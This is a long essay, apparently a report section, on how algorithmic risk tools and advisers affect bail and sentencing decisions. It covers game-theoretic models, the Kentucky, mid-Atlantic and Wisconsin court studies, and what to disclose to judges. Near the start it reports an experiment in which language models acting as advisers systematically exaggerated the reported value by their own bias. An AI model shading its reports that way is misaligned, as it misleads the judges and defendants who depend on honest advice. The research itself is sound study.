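The number of possible messages falls as the disagreement grows. (One sentence in Xu and Dean says the reverse, but the next sentence is correct.) At a disagreement of 0.25 or more, only one message is left, so the tool conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel show under somewhat more general conditions that the receiver does better when the two sides' aims are closer, provided the sides settle on the most informative equilibrium. They may not, because there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them, as Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*.

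Current language models do not behave like the designer in this theory. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight of them in the sender's position, told them the true value and the payoff rule, and varied the disagreement from 0 to 0.12. The models mostly reported the true value plus their own bias rather than an interval, so with a bias of 0.01 almost every report was 0.01 too high. Telling them to maximize their payoff made little difference. In a compatible theoretical result, *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) finds that algorithms that learn by trial and error can achieve higher payoffs in this game than the best equilibrium allows.

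A judge who knows the adviser's bias learns more from a constant exaggeration than from an honest interval, because subtracting the exaggeration gives the exact true value. But the same exaggeration steers a judge who takes the number at face value toward the decision the adviser wants. The experiment used off-the-shelf models and stated the bias in a prompt. A model that a vendor trained on judges' actual decisions might behave more as the theory predicts.

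### How a disclosure rule can help the designer

In the supervision example, the judge allows for the designer's slant, so it doesn't change the average level of supervision, which is what the judge would have chosen with full information. This is why the designer's loss in the table is always the judge's loss plus *b*². But because the judge doesn't trust the designer, the judge often orders much too little or much too much supervision.

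If the tool had to report ω exactly, the judge's loss would fall to zero and the designer's from 0.0184 to 0.0025. Before any case arrives, both would therefore prefer verified reports to cheap talk. But the designer cannot credibly promise to report exactly. When ω is 0.40, reporting 0.45 to a trusting judge would reduce the designer's loss on that case to zero, and the judge knows this. An outside rule can supply the missing commitment if someone checks that the number on the screen is the one the model produced. A vendor that lobbies against such a rule may be opposing something that would make its own product more useful.

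A similar result holds in online shopping. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026), a platform decides which product to show prominently and consumers decide where to look. Consumers learn little from the display when the algorithm that chooses it is opaque. Making the algorithm transparent can leave both the platform and consumers better off than they would be in the platform's preferred outcome with an opaque algorithm.

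*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies games in which lying is possible but costly, a middle ground between cheap talk and games in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A law that punished false scores but let a vendor keep its method secret would fall somewhere between these two cases.

The shared benefit depends on both sides disliking large errors and disagreeing by the same small amount in every case. In bail decisions, however, the judge has only two options, and the designer may want the same one almost every time.

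### Committing to a rule that favors one side

Suppose the designer can choose a rule and commit to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study this in *Bayesian Persuasion*, and their leading example is a courtroom. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both errors equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses what investigation to run, and the law requires him to report its full result honestly.

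With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, because each is only 30% likely to be guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that flags every guilty defendant and some of the innocent ones. The judge will convict a flagged defendant as long as at least half of those flagged are guilty, so the prosecutor's best test wrongly flags 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, or 3/7 of them. The judge then convicts 60 defendants, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

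She also gains nothing from the test. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 unflagged innocent ones, a total of 70, which is the same number she would have gotten right by acquitting everyone.

Publishing the flagging rule would not change this result, because the model already assumes that the judge knows the rule. The prosecutor never lies and hides nothing about the method, but the same flag covers two very different groups of people, and the judge can tell them apart only by seeing the evidence behind it.

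The same thing can happen with the bail algorithm from the running example. Its data show a high-risk pattern for 280 of 1,000 defendants, and 120 of those 280 would commit misconduct. The other 720 have a low-risk pattern, and 80 of them would commit misconduct, a risk of 11%. If the designer weighs a wrongful release nine times as heavily as a wrongful detention, the designer wants to detain anyone with a risk above 10%, which means all 1,000 defendants. The judge's threshold is still 25%.

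The designer's best rule flags the 280 and 360 randomly chosen low-risk defendants. Of these 640 people, 160 would commit misconduct, or exactly 25%. The judge in this example releases at exactly 25%, so a careful designer would flag one person fewer. The table compares this rule with the alternatives and leaves out relatives.

| What the judge receives | Defendants detained | Judge's loss | Designer's loss |
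|---|---|---|---|
| Messages the designer can choose freely in each case | 0 | 600 | 1,800 |
| A flag, under a known rule that the designer chose | 640 | 600 | 840 |
| The data behind the flag | 280 | 400 | 880 |
| A flag for everyone, which the judge mistakes for an honest one | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |

In the first row, the tool ends up recommending "detain" for everybody and the judge ignores it, as with the lazy tool. The designer needs only a credible, published rule to reach the outcome in the second row. That rule cuts the designer's loss by more than half, puts 640 people in jail, and leaves the judge no better off than with no tool.

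Publishing the rule does help the judge in the last row, who trusts an uninformative flag and could then ignore it, returning to a loss of 600. To get below 600, the judge needs the underlying data, or at least a score that distinguishes the two groups.

The designer does only slightly worse in the third row, with a loss of 880 rather than 840. The loss is 1,800 when nobody believes the tool, so the designer would be far better off with a law requiring disclosure of the data than with judges who ignored the recommendations.

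A designer could still get around such a disclosure requirement by never producing the detailed evidence. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor chooses what to investigate, so the finer evidence that would separate the innocent from the guilty may never exist. Similarly, a vendor that must disclose every score it computes can build a tool that computes only crude ones. A disclosure rule therefore needs some minimum standard for how well the tool separates high-risk from low-risk defendants.

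The judge's own information offers some protection, because a flag that only just reaches the threshold is easy to outweigh. Suppose the judge also sees whether a relative has come to court. Among the 640 flagged defendants, the risk is 10% for those with a relative there and 40% for those without, so the judge detains only 320 of them and the total loss is 408. But the designer can adapt to this too. Without any advice, this judge detains all 480 defendants who come alone, and no rule could get any of the others detained. The designer's best tool is therefore now one that gives the same output for every defendant. The judge's loss is 440 with that tool, and would be 376 with the real data.

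### Fixed checklists and quiet changes

The models of steering and cheap talk mostly assume a designer who can adapt the tool's reports to the judge, so they explain little about many of the tools used in criminal courts. These tools are short, published checklists that assign fixed points for things like earlier convictions and missed court dates. A checklist of this kind cannot give different scores to a strict judge and a lenient one, and its scores cannot become more distorted each time a judge learns to correct for the distortion.

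The persuasion model still applies, because commitment means fixing a rule in advance and publishing it. The designer influences the judge by choosing which defendants to group together. If defendants with different risks still get different scores, a judge can correct for a slant by learning how often people with each score miss court. But if defendants with risks of 11% and 43% are put in the same category, experience with the tool won't help the judge tell them apart.

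Experience can partly replace publication. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, had language models play classic persuasion problems, including one in a courtroom, and reproduced the theoretical results. They note that over a long interaction the two sides learn each other's strategies, which has much the same effect as commitment. Bail judges have difficulty learning this way because they never see what detained defendants would have done, so they cannot tell when the adviser has started to recommend detention for safer people.

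That makes unannounced changes the main danger with a fixed tool. For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules of ICE's tool through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit. The rules had changed several times since the tool came into use in 2012. ICE had altered the points for some offenses and the thresholds for each risk level, so some characteristics that once counted as low risk now counted as moderate. One purpose was to reduce how often supervisors overrode the tool. The changes brought the tool's recommendations closer to the supervisors' decisions, which would raise the rate of agreement without making either more accurate. Hausman suggests that agencies should make policy changes of this kind as openly as any others. For a published checklist, that could simply mean sending judges a dated notice whenever a cut-off changes, with the share of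 defendants in each category before and after.

### A second adviser

A judge who distrusts the court's tool can now put the facts into a general AI assistant and ask for another estimate. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) work out how an adviser should respond. In their model, the adviser can predict what the assistant will answer but does not know whether the person being advised will consult it. That person averages the available numbers, weighting each by how much they trust its source, without trying to correct for any slant in the advice.

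Suppose a judge starts from the 20% base rate and gives the court tool's score equal weight. If the judge also consults an assistant, its answer gets as much weight as the other two combined. The designer wants the judge to believe the risk is 40%, and the assistant's answer would be 20%.

| How often the judge asks the assistant | Score the designer reports | Judge's estimate without asking | Judge's estimate after asking |
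|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 40% | – |
| In two cases out of three | 73% | 47% | 33% |
| Always | 100% | – | 40% |

A judge who always asks the assistant gets no protection, because the designer exaggerates enough to cancel out the assistant's answer. (A score cannot go above 100%, so the designer could not fully cancel out the answer of an assistant that the judge trusted more.) The designer misses the target only when it is uncertain whether the judge will ask, and with these weights the miss is largest when the judge asks in two thirds of cases. But the uncertainty harms some defendants, because when the judge does not ask, the estimate is 47%, further from the assistant's 20% than it would be if no assistant existed.

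An experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri gives some support to the averaging assumption. In it, 69 people forecast outcomes for an imaginary city. When they saw advice from two AI systems, they gave weight to both and kept about a third of the weight on their own first guess. But people playing an online forecasting game have less reason than a judge to wonder who is behind the advice.

A judge who does wonder whether the adviser wants a different decision can benefit more from a second adviser, if the two lean in different directions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults several AI systems, each made by a company that wants to sell its own drug. None of the systems shares the doctor's aims, but the sales motives cancel out when averaged. The paper proves that if some weighted mix of the advisers' aims matches the user's, the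 user can do as well in equilibrium as with one perfectly aligned adviser. The result assumes that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best decision, that each company commits in advance to how its system will behave, and that the user knows how each system behaves. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that full revelation is possible with two or more advisers, even with cheap talk, when the facts in dispute have more than one dimension.

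In the supervision example, a second tool whose designer wanted 0.05 less supervision than the judge would meet Collina and colleagues' condition exactly, because the average of the two designers' losses is the judge's loss plus a constant. A tool commissioned by the public defender's office might come close, but a second commercial tool probably would not. If both vendors fear headlines about released defendants, both want more detention than the judge does, and no weighted average of their aims matches the judge's.

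Competition for customers is unlikely to solve this by itself. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that rival providers have to reveal everything they know to win a user who can choose between them. A bail judge usually can't choose, because the court administration has already bought the tool, possibly for its own reasons.

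## What judges do when an algorithm advises them

The four views lead to different predictions about real courts. Researchers can measure differences in two areas: what happens when a judge who already knows a defendant's score also gets a recommendation, and how well judges' overrides turn out.

| View | Effect of adding a recommendation to a known score | Quality of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| The judge adds information | None | Better than the algorithm |
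| Checking is costly | Judges follow it to save effort, mostly in cases that take long to work through | Rare but good, because judges override only after checking |
| The recommendation shifts blame | Decisions move towards the recommended action, mostly when the public is watching | Good if judges fear blame, poor if they override to look able |
| The adviser has other aims | Judges who notice discount it, and the rest follow it | As good as the algorithm at ranking defendants by risk, but with the line drawn elsewhere |

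A real judge can fit several rows at once, so a study is most useful when it holds some of these influences fixed.

All the advisory tools in the court studies below are simple scoring checklists. Unlike a language model, they cannot read a case file or argue for their conclusions.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to a score

In Kentucky, judges usually set bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer who has interviewed the defendant describes the case, and the judge decides in a few minutes. From March 2011 to June 2013, the officer also had a score based on twelve yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and an earlier felony conviction added one. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the risk level but not the number of points.

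On June 8, 2011, a state law added a recommendation to the risk scores. It advised judges not to require money for the release of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation just by giving a reason, such as "flight risk".

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of information from the effect of incentives. The "no money bail" recommendation gave judges no information about risk beyond the "low" or "moderate" label they already had. If recommendations affect decisions only by informing judges, bail decisions should have stayed the same. If recommendations also reduce the blame judges face when a release goes wrong, lenient bail (Albright's term for bail without money) should have become more common, but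 only in the low and moderate groups.

In data on more than 130,000 cases, the rate of lenient bail in those groups started at 31% and rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

A narrower comparison is between defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points, who are almost equally risky. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because judges also heard these defendants described as "moderate" rather than "high" risk, and they were less likely to have a felony record. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2. That is an increase of about 40% relative to defendants with 14 points,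 16% of whom got lenient bail.

This figure may be slightly too high. Before June 2011, the officer did not have to mention the risk level, so some judges may have started hearing the level and the recommendation at the same time. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looks at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react to the level the same way whenever they hear it, they heard it in about 80% of the earlier cases. Allowing for the other 20% puts the recommendation's effect between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for these marginal cases. This range does not include sampling error, which is considerable because the data cover less than three months before the law.

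### Was it blame?

The same law ran to about 150 pages and made other changes. It told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, which could have changed who came before a judge, so Albright leaves those offenses out. As a further check, Albright looks at people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk points. Judges hardly needed a risk level to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

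That check also counts against a rival explanation from the second view, that the recommendation saved judges the work of turning a risk level into a decision, because these cases took very little work anyway. But the check cannot rule out that judges simply obeyed. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and a judge might follow it out of respect for lawmakers without thinking about blame. Albright's own interpretation, quoted in McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), is that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

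Albright's anecdotes support this. During bail reform in New York, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone, a Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

The bail example needs a small change to fit Kentucky. In the example, the judge suffered an extra loss only when a release failed after a "detain" recommendation, so a recommendation to release left the threshold at 25%. In Kentucky, recommendations to be lenient made judges more lenient. If blame explains this, the recommendations must have reduced a loss that judges already feared. Suppose a judge expects blame worth 4 for any failed release, on top of society's loss of 3. Without a recommendation, the judge releases only at risks up to 1/(1 + 3 + 4), or 12.5%.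 If a recommendation to release removes half the blame, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17%. If it removes all the blame, the threshold rises to the correct 25%. A recommendation to release can therefore undo a distortion that existed before the algorithm.

Kentucky is also an example of an adviser with its own aims. The legislature wanted a smaller jail population, and its cut-off led to lenient bail being recommended in 90% of cases, while judges had been granting it in only 32%. To match the judges' existing practice, the recommendation would have had to cover only scores below 4 instead of below 14. After the law, judges moved less than a quarter of the way from their old practice to full compliance. The legislature openly disagreed with the judges and still changed many decisions, but judges overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases that had one.

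### Who responded, and for how long

A March 2024 version of Albright's paper includes an analysis by race, which the 2025 version leaves out. Before the law, Black and white defendants got lenient bail at nearly the same rate, about 30%. The recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail if judges had followed every recommendation, but the actual gap was 9.3 points.

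Most of the racial difference in response came from differences between judges. When Albright allows each judge to react to the law differently, the racial difference shrinks by 75% and is no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. If the Black share of a judge's defendants was 10 points higher, the judge's response was about 4 points smaller. Albright suggests that these judges may have been more experienced, or may have seen more of their releases fail. The statewide recommendation widened the racial gap because some courts largely ignored it.

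Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, had already studied the same law and found weaker effects. Judges changed the bail they set considerably, but the number of people released before trial rose only a little, and both changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The two studies are compatible because many defendants can pay the bail a judge sets and would have gone home with or without the recommendation. A court that wants to know whether a tool keeps people out of jail should count releases as well as bail orders.

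Whether Kentucky judges responded more to the recommendation for the safest defendants depends on whether the change is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. The recommendation raised lenient bail by 14.8 percentage points for defendants with no risk points and by 10.1 percentage points for those with 13. Because lenient bail was already much more common in the first group, its relative increase was only 25%, compared with 60% in the second.

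### How to grade an override

The evidence from Kentucky shows that recommendations change decisions, but the first view holds only if judges also override the right recommendations. This is hard to test because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues worked around this problem using data on 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city.

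They first remove disagreements about the release threshold by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. A judge may override the tool simply because they prefer to release more people, which is not evidence of their skill at predicting misconduct. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare the outcome with that of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does but uses a different threshold will get exactly the algorithm's result.

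Some of the defendants whom the algorithm would release are in jail, so the researchers cannot observe whether they would have committed misconduct if released. To estimate this, the researchers use the court's rota, which in effect assigns judges to cases at random, so that all judges see a similar mix of defendants. If one judge released every defendant with a score below some cut-off, the misconduct rate among those defendants would be the true rate for everyone below the cut-off. In practice, the researchers plot each judge's release rate and the misconduct rate of that judge's defendants for this group, draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. They repeat this for a series of cut-offs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

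The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everybody.

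The method does not depend heavily on the extended line. When the researchers extend it only as far as the most lenient judge and assume the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still do worse. The estimate that 10% of judges do better is less certain. It amounts to about six of the 62 judges, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth. Judges who did well in their first cases tended to do well in later ones, so the differences between judges are not just luck.

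For the first view, this is bad news about most judges. It also fits poorly with judges who save effort by signing whatever the tool recommends, because these judges overrode 18% of recommendations, including 54% of those to detain. (The study counts defendants as released if they got out by paying money bail, so some of these overrides may have depended on the defendant's savings.)

The study is also limited as evidence about hearings, because the judges usually made up their minds from a written report before speaking to anyone. The hearing then lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and almost never a prosecutor present. The report contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness or details of the charge. But a fact like a brother with a car would probably have come up too late, if at all, so judges who listened before deciding might do better.

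### What the better judges do differently

Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues compare two broader groups. The weaker group contains judges who are at least 90% likely to do worse than the algorithm. The stronger group contains all the others, and on average it beats the algorithm by 1.5 percentage points of misconduct.

The stronger judges override the algorithm as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar scores and records. The two groups do not differ clearly in experience, sex, race, party or legal training. The only clear difference in background is that former police officers are about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

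The stronger and weaker judges differ in how they use facts the algorithm lacks. A model predicts each judge's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. These predicted decisions are about equally good for both groups, and slightly worse than the algorithm's. The extra facts make the stronger judges' real decisions better than their predicted ones, and the weaker judges' real decisions worse.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address, which predict little, and too little to warnings from court officers, which predict more. In a survey, they also ranked demographic factors such as race higher than the stronger judges did. The stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. They were also more likely to order supervision or drug and alcohol conditions. Some of their success may therefore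 come from those conditions reducing misconduct rather than from better predictions about whom to release.

The groups also reacted differently to shocking events. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate in unrelated cases fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. The weaker judges accounted for the whole effect. Angelova and colleagues treat this as overreaction to an event that provides almost no information about the next defendant. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain the drop, since a judge who has just seen a release go badly wrong may expect more scrutiny of the next one.

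### Judges may have other aims

A judge who releases a risky defendant may not be making a mistake. The defendant may be caring for small children, or the judge may be much less concerned about a missed court date than about a violent crime. The study would still record either release as a poor prediction.

Angelova and colleagues note that the law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, then test whether the most likely other aims could explain the judges' poor results. If judges cared mostly about serious crime, they should do better when the analysis weights each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, but 91% still do worse than the algorithm. If less accurate judges were giving up accuracy for racial fairness, they should be fairer, but it is the more accurate judges who tend to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally. If judges favored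 certain kinds of people, the poor results should disappear within groups of similar defendants, but in every group the researchers examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

This deals well with aims that follow recorded traits, but less well with aims such as leniency toward parents of small children, who could be in any of those groups. A judge who made many such exceptions would rank below the algorithm at preventing misconduct but might still make decisions that the public would approve of. The researchers accept that if judges have such aims, the results show a failure to meet the legal standard but not necessarily poor prediction. But mercy alone seems unlikely to explain why so many judges do worse than chance, particularly since a missing telephone number makes them stricter.

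The objection is much stronger in sentencing, where the law recognizes several aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent crimes. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long seen youth as a reason for mercy. Many judges who overrode the tool for a 19-year-old probably accepted its prediction but did not think it justified a longer sentence.

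### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment in an experiment. The tool uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their charges and record to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit for release. Court commissioners made the decisions at first hearings and did not have to follow the tool (Dane County Community Justice Council, *2024 Year in Review*). For two and a half years, they received the assessment for a randomly chosen half of eligible defendants (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

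Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in about 75% of cases, compared with 70% when they did not see it. The difference before rounding was 5.6 points. The counts in the paper give the following rates of cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge does not see it | Cash bail when the judge sees it |
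|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

Advice made judges stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, so the total hardly changed. If judges mainly feared headlines about failed releases, most of the change would be in the first row. The change there is larger, and the one in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. But judges who found the tool informative could produce the same pattern. Unlike in Kentucky, the judges in the comparison group saw neither the scores nor the advice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of information from the effect of blame.

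Random assignment makes it possible to compare errors without knowing what detained people would have done if released. In a hypothetical example, 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and judges have the tool for only one group. They either release or detain each defendant. Because the split is random, about the same unknown number *N* in each group would commit misconduct if released. Judges detain 250 people in each group. Among those released, 150 commit misconduct in the group without the tool and 140 in the group with it.

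The judges have then detained *N* − 150 of the future offenders without the tool and *N* − 140 with it, so there are ten fewer wrongful releases with the tool. Since the number detained is the same, there are also ten fewer wrongful detentions. Both results hold for any *N*.

In the real trial, the tool made no significant difference to either kind of error. This is some evidence against the idea that judges decide better with a score than without one, but weak evidence about the value of the information, because seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it in only about one case in eighteen. That left little room for accuracy to improve.

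The design of the trial may have reduced the response as well. The same decision-maker handled cases with and without the assessment. Someone who regularly reads the tool's output soon learns how it scores an old conviction or a missed court date, and can apply that to defendants who have no assessment. The tool would then influence some decisions in the comparison group too. Judges who know that researchers are studying them may also take more care in every case. Assigning whole courts to use the tool or not would avoid the first problem, but the trial would need many more courts.

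Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool alone would do worse than the judges, mainly because it would set cash bail for more people who would not have committed misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic study, the algorithm beat most judges, but it had to release as many people as the judge did, so only its ranking of defendants mattered. The Wisconsin tool kept its own cut-off, which recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while judges set it for about 25%. The two results are compatible because a tool can rank people well and still have a cut-off that is too strict.

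The results also depend on how errors are defined and weighted. Only 5% of defendants in the trial were arrested for a new violent crime. If preventing such crimes were the only reason for cash bail, a tool that recommended it for more than a third of defendants would have to be wrong about most of those it flagged. Counting wrongful releases and wrongful detentions equally also favors the more lenient decision-maker. If a wrongful release counted three times as much, the tool would look better than it does in a simple count of errors.

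The researchers also tested a large language model in the judge's place, and it too classified defendants less accurately than the judge. This result was published in 2024, and models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to current ones. It also concerns a model that replaces the judge. A model that advises the judge could, for instance, find a relevant fact in a long file or give a convincing explanation for a bad recommendation. A judge might check such advice less than a number from a twelve-question form, or might find it easier to check because it gives reasons.

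### Why agreement is hard to interpret

Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defense asked for a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The score may have changed the official's estimate of the risk, saved further thought about a difficult case, or given the official a justification if the defendant disappeared. Any of these reasons would have led to the same decision.

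None of the court studies recorded what judges believed before they saw the advice or how long they spent checking it, so the second view has the least direct evidence for or against it. There is more direct evidence on the third view. The Kentucky recommendation changed decisions without changing the scores, and the election study by Angelova and colleagues also suggests that blame plays a role. But the judges in Kentucky may instead have been obeying the legislature.

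An experiment could separate these explanations better. A court would randomly give judges either the score alone or the score with a recommendation, and would also randomly decide whether outsiders could later see the recommendation. If recommendations only inform judges, neither difference should matter. If judges use recommendations to save effort, the effect should be larger on busy days and the same whether or not outsiders can see them. If judges fear public blame, recommendations should matter mainly when outsiders can see them.

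The court could also ask judges to write down their own estimate of the risk before seeing the score, which would show directly what each judge adds. But this might change how judges respond to the score. A judge who has just written "20%" may be less willing to revise that estimate after seeing a score of 43%.

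## What should be disclosed, and to whom

The effect of disclosing a fact depends on who learns it. If a court publishes the points its bail tool gives for each answer, a defense lawyer can spot a mistake in a score, a rival vendor can copy the tool, and a defendant might try to look safer than they are. The judge may be too busy to read the points. It is more useful to ask what each audience would do with a particular fact than whether an algorithm should be transparent.

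### What to tell the judge

A court could tell the judge which inputs the tool used, how accurate it is, what score the recommendation is based on, and what the designer wanted to achieve.

| Fact | Main reason to tell the judge | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | First view: the judge can avoid counting the same fact twice | How much weight each new fact deserves |
| Accuracy | Second view: the judge can work out whether checking is worth the effort | Which cases to check, if the figure is only an average |
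| Score | First and fourth views: the judge can tell apart defendants who get the same recommendation | Blame, since a high score can act as a warning too |
| Designer's objective | Fourth view: the judge can recognize a slanted recommendation | The information that the designer left out |

None of these facts does much about the fear of blame, which is a reason to show the score without the word "detain".

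The judge can also use the score to decide where to spend time. In the running example, finding a relative in court divides the odds of misconduct by three, and finding none doubles them. With a release threshold of 25%, looking for a relative can change the decision only if the defendant's risk was between about 14% and 50% beforehand. A judge who sees scores can skip this check for everyone else.

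The designer's objective can be a single number, such as how many wrongful detentions the designer would accept to avoid one wrongful release. In the persuasion example, a trusting judge who learned that this number was nine would have reason to ignore an uninformative flag, but would still need the score to tell which defendants were risky.

### Choosing which facts to show

A judge cannot read dozens of inputs in a five-minute hearing. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study algorithms that pick out a few facts from each case instead of giving a prediction. They compare a sophisticated decision-maker, who knows how the algorithm chooses facts and learns from the choice, with a naive one, who ignores how the facts were chosen and assumes average values for the rest. Suppose a tool always shows the most worrying fact in the file, and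 for one defendant this is an old speeding offense. A sophisticated judge concludes that the file contains nothing worse, while a naive judge assumes the rest of the file is average.

A true fact can mislead a naive judge. Take a defendant who starts at the 20% base rate, has missed a court date and has a steady job. The missed date multiplies the odds of misconduct by 1.5, as in the earlier example, and suppose the job multiplies them by two thirds. The two effects cancel out, so the risk stays at 20% and the judge should release the defendant. If the tool shows only the missed date, the naive judge estimates 27% and detains the defendant, but would have released them if the tool had shown nothing. Guo and Spiess likewise find that the best algorithm sometimes shows fewer facts than it could.

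With any algorithm, a sophisticated person does at least as well as a naive one. But the ideal design for sophisticated people can use the choice of which facts to show as a code. For example, a tool could show the age of every high-risk defendant and the zip code of every low-risk one. A judge who knew the code would learn the risk level, but a naive judge would learn only an age or a zip code. Guo and Spiess prove that designs made for sophisticated people can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and that finding the best such design can be computationally intractable. They recommend designing for naive people, although sophisticated people can then learn much less than they could have.

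In a test with simulated decision-makers and data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul, a simple version of the method chose up to ten facts to show about each home. This more than halved the loss compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. However, the algorithm in the model observes everything about a home, including the price, so it can choose facts that lead to the right answer. A bail algorithm can't do this, because nobody knows yet whether the defendant will abscond.

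Showing the judge facts taken straight from the file avoids the errors that a language model's summary may contain. But a designer with other aims can still deceive by choosing which true facts to show, as Guo and Spiess acknowledge. The court should therefore tell the judge how the tool selects facts and let the judge open the full list.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Early experiments were discouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who were shown how the model calculated its prices were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes than those who were not, apparently because they had too much information. In the same year, Bansal, Wu and colleagues reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*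 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right.

Later studies of explanation and disclosure had better results. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Guo and Spiess also cite a 2025 study by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in which telling people about an algorithm's features made them less likely to give its advice the same weight in every case.

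These results fit the first two views. An explanation helps if it makes checking quicker or shows people what information the algorithm lacks, and a page of coefficients may do neither. None of these studies tested judges, so a court should test an explanation on its own judges, with some deliberate errors in the scores, before relying on it.

### What suppliers reveal without a law

The court can pass on only the information that the supplier gives it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a supplier might reveal everything voluntarily, an argument known as unraveling.

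Suppose four vendors sell tools that are right in 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of cases. Courts pay more for accuracy, and anyone can verify a published figure. If all four vendors stay silent, a court can only assume the average of 75%, so the best vendor publishes. The average of the other three is 70%, so the 80% vendor publishes. That leaves an average of 65%, so the 70% vendor publishes too, and everyone can work out that the silent vendor's figure is 60%. As CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes it, each round makes silence look worse until all the firms have disclosed.

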